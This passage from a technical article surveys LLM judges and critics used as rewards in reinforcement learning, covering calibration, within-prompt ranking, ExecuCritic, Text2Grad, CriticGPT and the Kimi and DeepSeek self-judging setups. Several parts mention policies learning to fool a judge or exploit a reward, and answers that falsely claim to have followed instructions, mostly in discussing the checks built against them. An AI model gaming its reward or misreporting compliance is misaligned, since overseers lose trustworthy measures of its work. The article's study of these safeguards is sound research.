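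The experiment shows that a judge can replace the answer key on these problems, but not that calibration is the reason. The ordinary judge had nearly twice the calibration error, yet the policy trained with it scored only 1.3 points lower, and the interval for that difference includes zero. FuturixAI's judge was also slightly better at ranking. In groups with one correct answer out of eight, it ranked that answer first 59.3% of the time, compared with 52.3% for the ordinary judge. In 57% of groups, all eight answers were right or all were wrong, so better ranking could not help there.

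The judge's scores were no longer calibrated when the company trained the policy only on the 1,758 problems it mostly failed. The judge gave answers to these problems an average probability of 0.28 of being correct, but only 17% were correct. The calibration correction had been fitted on problems of mixed difficulty and did not suit a set where most answers were wrong. The policy doesn't seem to have caused the overestimate by learning to fool the judge, because the share of wrong answers that the judge accepted stayed at 9% to 10%.

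In that run, accuracy on MATH500 rose to 74.1%, compared with 75.3% for a policy trained on the same problems with the answer key, a difference that could be chance. FuturixAI attributes the shortfall to overconfidence and suggests refitting on about 100 labelled hard answers. That may not be enough, because the reward also gave partial credit for the steps before the first error. This credit was worth about 0.26 on a typical failed attempt, even if the judge was certain that the final answer was wrong. Wrong answers received 0.41 on average and correct ones 0.73, so the partial credit was much of the reason the gap was narrow. All of these results come from a single random seed, one small policy and only maths problems.

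### Choosing among answers to one prompt

A judge's scores can agree with reference scores across a dataset and still be a poor guide to which answer to a given prompt is best. Some prompts are so easy that every answer to them is good. If the judge scores all of those answers high and all answers to hard prompts low, its scores will correlate with quality but won't help anyone choose between answers to the same prompt.

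Landesberg measured the effect in March 2026 on 5,000 chatbot prompts with four answers each. GPT-5 scored every answer out of 100. The correlation with the reference scores was 0.47 overall but only 0.27 after subtracting each prompt's average. In best-of-N selection, GPT-5 achieved 21.0% of the possible improvement over random choice, a measure the study calls recovery. For example, if random choice gave an average quality of 0.60 and perfect choice 0.80, a judge with this recovery would choose answers averaging 0.642.

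Ties were one cause. GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores, and two-thirds of the pairs of answers to the same prompt were tied. When it compared two answers directly, ties fell from 59.8% to 3.9% of 7,000 pairs, and recovery rose from 21.1% to 61.2%. The set included 500 easy pairs with a deliberately bad answer, which raised both recovery figures. But in a stricter best-of-4 test that accounted for the number of tokens used, comparing every pair did worse than scoring answers separately.

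Calibrating the scores of five judges with isotonic regression raised the overall correlation by about 23% on average but lowered recovery by 0.3 points. A developer who looked only at the correlation would think the judges had improved, although their choices were practically the same.

The same study reported the ECEs mentioned earlier, 0.12 for written probabilities and 0.27 for token probabilities, for GPT-5's estimates of how likely one answer was to be better than another. A narrow gap between the judge's scores was a weak guide to which prompts to send to a person. Uncertainty estimates based on repeated judgments or confidence intervals worked better, but still captured only 26% of the possible benefit.

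Stronger judges have less of a problem. On 500 of the prompts, GPT-5.2 had a correlation of 0.87 overall and 0.70 within prompts, and its recovery was 69.4%. But all five judges did worse within prompts than overall. Landesberg did not train a policy, but GRPO also depends on comparing answers to the same prompt. A pilot with only 24 prompts came closer to a GRPO group by taking all the answers from one model. Its overall correlation was 0.70 and its recovery was 2.2%. With so few prompts, this is at most a reason to run the same test before training.

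### Trusting a critic only when it agrees with the tests

Programming offers a way to check a critic inside each group, because tests show which programs work. Cao and He (2026), in *ExecuCritic*, train a coder and a critic together on one shared base model. The critic reads a program, writes a short diagnosis and gives the probability that the program passes. The coder's training then uses

advantage = A + α · ρ · S

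A is the usual GRPO advantage from the test results. S is the critic's score after subtracting the group's mean and dividing by its standard deviation, and α is fixed at 0.5. The weight ρ is the rank correlation between the critic's scores and the test results in that group. In this invented group of four programs, ρ is 0.45:

| Test result | Critic's score | Advantage from tests alone | Advantage with the critic |
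|---|---|---|---|
| pass | 0.9 | +1.00 | +1.26 |
| pass | 0.6 | +1.00 | +1.00 |
| fail | 0.7 | −1.00 | −0.91 |
| fail | 0.2 | −1.00 | −1.35 |

The tests alone treat the two programs that passed as equal, and likewise the two that failed. The critic distinguishes the programs within each pair. If its scores didn't correlate with the results, ρ would be 0 and only the tests would count.

ρ measures ranking, although the paper calls it a calibration gate. If all four scores were divided by ten, to 0.09, 0.06, 0.07 and 0.02, the advantages would stay the same, but the critic would give both working programs less than a 10% chance of passing. Cao and He measure calibration separately. Their critic had an ECE of 0.061, compared with 0.213 for a prompted critic without training. That improvement probably comes more from training the critic's verdict on the test results with the log loss, a proper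 scoring rule, than from the gate.

The weight also gives no basis for adding the critic's signal when every program in a group fails, because the test results don't vary and there is no correlation to compute. This is when the signal would be most useful. The formula gives every token in a program the same advantage, so it misses one of the paper's aims, which was to direct training to the faulty line.

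Qwen3-8B averaged 48.3% accuracy on six programming benchmarks, compared with 44.9% when trained on test results without a critic. Fixing the weight ρ at 1 gave 46.0%, so the weight seems to help. But the 48.3% includes up to three rounds in which the coder tries again after reading a critique. With a single round, accuracy was 46.9%, so over a third of the gain depends on retries when the system is in use.

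### What a critique adds for its cost

FuturixAI's judge scored the 256 answers of a training step in 146 seconds, less than half the length of the step. A judge that wrote eight critiques of 300 tokens for each answer would generate more than 600,000 tokens per step. The company estimates that critiquing judges generate 10 to 100 times as much text, but it did not train a policy with one, so the study can't show whether better verdicts would justify the extra text generation.

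A model can locate an error without writing a critique. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* also has the judge choose the first wrong step from a numbered list. As a test of these choices, the original policy restarted 800 failed solutions from just before and just after the flagged step. It reached the correct answer 13.3% of the time from before the step and 6.9% from after it, while there was no such difference for randomly chosen steps. If a developer needs only a number for training on maths, a critique is therefore useful only if it makes the verdicts more accurate. Its clearer advantage is that it can explain what is wrong and how to fix it.

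#### Revising an answer

In *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation*, Kim, Khalifa and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-8B revise the same writing samples with different kinds of feedback, and with no feedback as a control. The samples averaged 72.33 points before revision.

| Feedback | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| None | 0.97 |
| Generic critique | 1.01 |
| Trained critic's critique of a different answer | 0.55 |
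| Critique by an untrained 120-billion-parameter critic | 1.49 |
| Trained critic's critique of this answer | 2.78 |

A second attempt alone would have produced about a third of the best gain. Mismatched critiques gave a smaller gain than no critique, so irrelevant feedback can be worse than none. Generic feedback made almost no difference, which is a reason to test for it in the ways described earlier.

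Kim and colleagues also found that a judge rated larger critics' critiques higher, but the same policy didn't reliably revise better with them. Larger policies made much better use of the same critique. Kim and colleagues therefore train their 8-billion-parameter critic on the whole revision. A judge reads the original answer, the critique and the revised answer, then rates whether the critique found a real weakness, whether the policy followed it and whether that aspect of the answer improved.

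They then trained the policy to prefer its successful revisions to its first drafts, to improve those drafts. With a critic trained only once, the policy scored 75.96 on the benchmark. When the critic and policy were trained alternately for three rounds, using the same total number of training examples, the policy scored 76.72. In a blind comparison on 50 prompts, human reviewers preferred the answers of the policy trained with the updated critic on 36 and those of the other policy on 5. A critic can therefore become outdated as the policy changes, much as a score can lose its calibration, although updating the critic added less than one point on the benchmark.

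#### Turning a critique into rewards for single words

An ordinary reward model gives the whole answer a single score, and the training algorithm has to infer which parts raised or lowered it. *Text2Grad* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a critique to assign rewards to parts of an answer. Its reward model writes a critique and then lists good and poor phrases from the answer. Tokens in good phrases get +1, those in poor phrases get −1, and the rest get 0.

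In one example, the policy had to write a program that checks whether two strings of brackets balance when joined in either order. Its code never tested the joined strings. A conventional reward model gave the code a score of −2, which showed that something was wrong but not where. The critiquing model identified the missing checks and the loop that needed rewriting.

On four programming tests, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct averaged 61.1% before training, 62.5% after PPO with one reward per answer and 66.1% with *Text2Grad*. The gain depends heavily on the quality of the labels. GPT-4o labelled the reward model's training examples after reasoning about each answer. When it labelled phrases without that reasoning, the policy ended at 59.2%, lower than before training. A wrong label makes a good phrase less likely, which can do more harm than a vague reward for the whole answer. Labels are also harder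 to get right outside programming. On general questions, only 46% of the tokens that the reward model marked as poor were also marked by GPT-4o.

Phrase-level rewards have trouble with omissions because there is no text to mark. In one example from the paper, the critique is that a summary leaves out a writer's fear of rejection. The phrases marked as poor are "first time author" and "finding a good editor", although the problem is what's missing. A revision could add the missing point.

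### Helping human reviewers

In the 2022 OpenAI study described earlier, people found more planted flaws when they could read a model's critiques. OpenAI continued this work in 2024 with CriticGPT, a model that wrote critiques of code for human reviewers. People using it caught more bugs than people working alone, and reported fewer nonexistent bugs than CriticGPT did by itself.

Imaginary faults matter because most answers from a good policy are correct. Suppose 10 of 100 answers contain an error, and a critic objects to 90% of the faulty answers and 30% of the correct ones. It will object to 9 faulty answers and 27 correct ones, so three out of four objections will be false alarms. A reviewer who trusts every critique will reject many correct answers. With a calibrated score of 0.75 next to the objection, the reviewer would know that the answer is probably correct.

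A test of a critic should count both the flaws that reviewers find and the sound answers they reject after reading a false critique. To measure both, a developer can give reviewers a mixture of sound and faulty answers, with true critiques, false critiques or none. If the test left out false critiques, a persuasive critic could look helpful even if it often misled people.

### DeepSeek-V4, Kimi K2 and Kimi K3

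Developers of large models already use judges of this kind. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes how, for tasks that are hard to check, DeepSeek replaced reward models that return only a number with a generative reward model that evaluates answers against rubrics. The policy itself acts as this judge, and reinforcement learning improves its judging along with its answers. DeepSeek calls the resulting scores highly robust and says the method needs few human annotations, but its description of the judge gives no measurements.

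Moonshot's Kimi K2 also judges its own answers. According to the *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025), it compares them in pairs using several sets of rubrics, including one meant to stop the policy from exploiting the reward. For some instructions, a separate check looks for answers that falsely claim to have followed them. Moonshot also keeps training the critic on the policy's latest answers to problems with checkable solutions, which addresses the drift described at the start of this section. The report says the critic "continuously recalibrates its evaluation standards", but this refers to keeping up with the policy, and the description includes no test of calibration.

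When one model is both policy and judge, and the policy gives a wrong answer because it has learned something false, the judge probably has the same error and will accept the answer. Checkable problems can correct such errors in maths and code. Moonshot expects the improvement to carry over to judging essays and open questions, where there is no answer key to confirm it.

*Kimi K3* (2026), published in July, introduced a successor with 2.8 trillion parameters. According to *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, K3's judge is an agent that writes a rubric and then ranks the answers in a tournament of pairwise comparisons. FuturixAI also found that neither DeepSeek nor Moonshot reports whether the judge's scores are calibrated for any of these three models. Moonshot lists finer handling of calibrated uncertainty as future work for K2. FuturixAI has an interest in pointing this out because calibration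 is the main advantage it claims for its own judge, but the earlier review of nine recent models and model families also found no calibration measure in any of their reports. The two Kimi judges compare answers instead of scoring them one at a time, so Moonshot could test calibration by checking whether people agree with 80% of the preferences in which the judge has 80% confidence.
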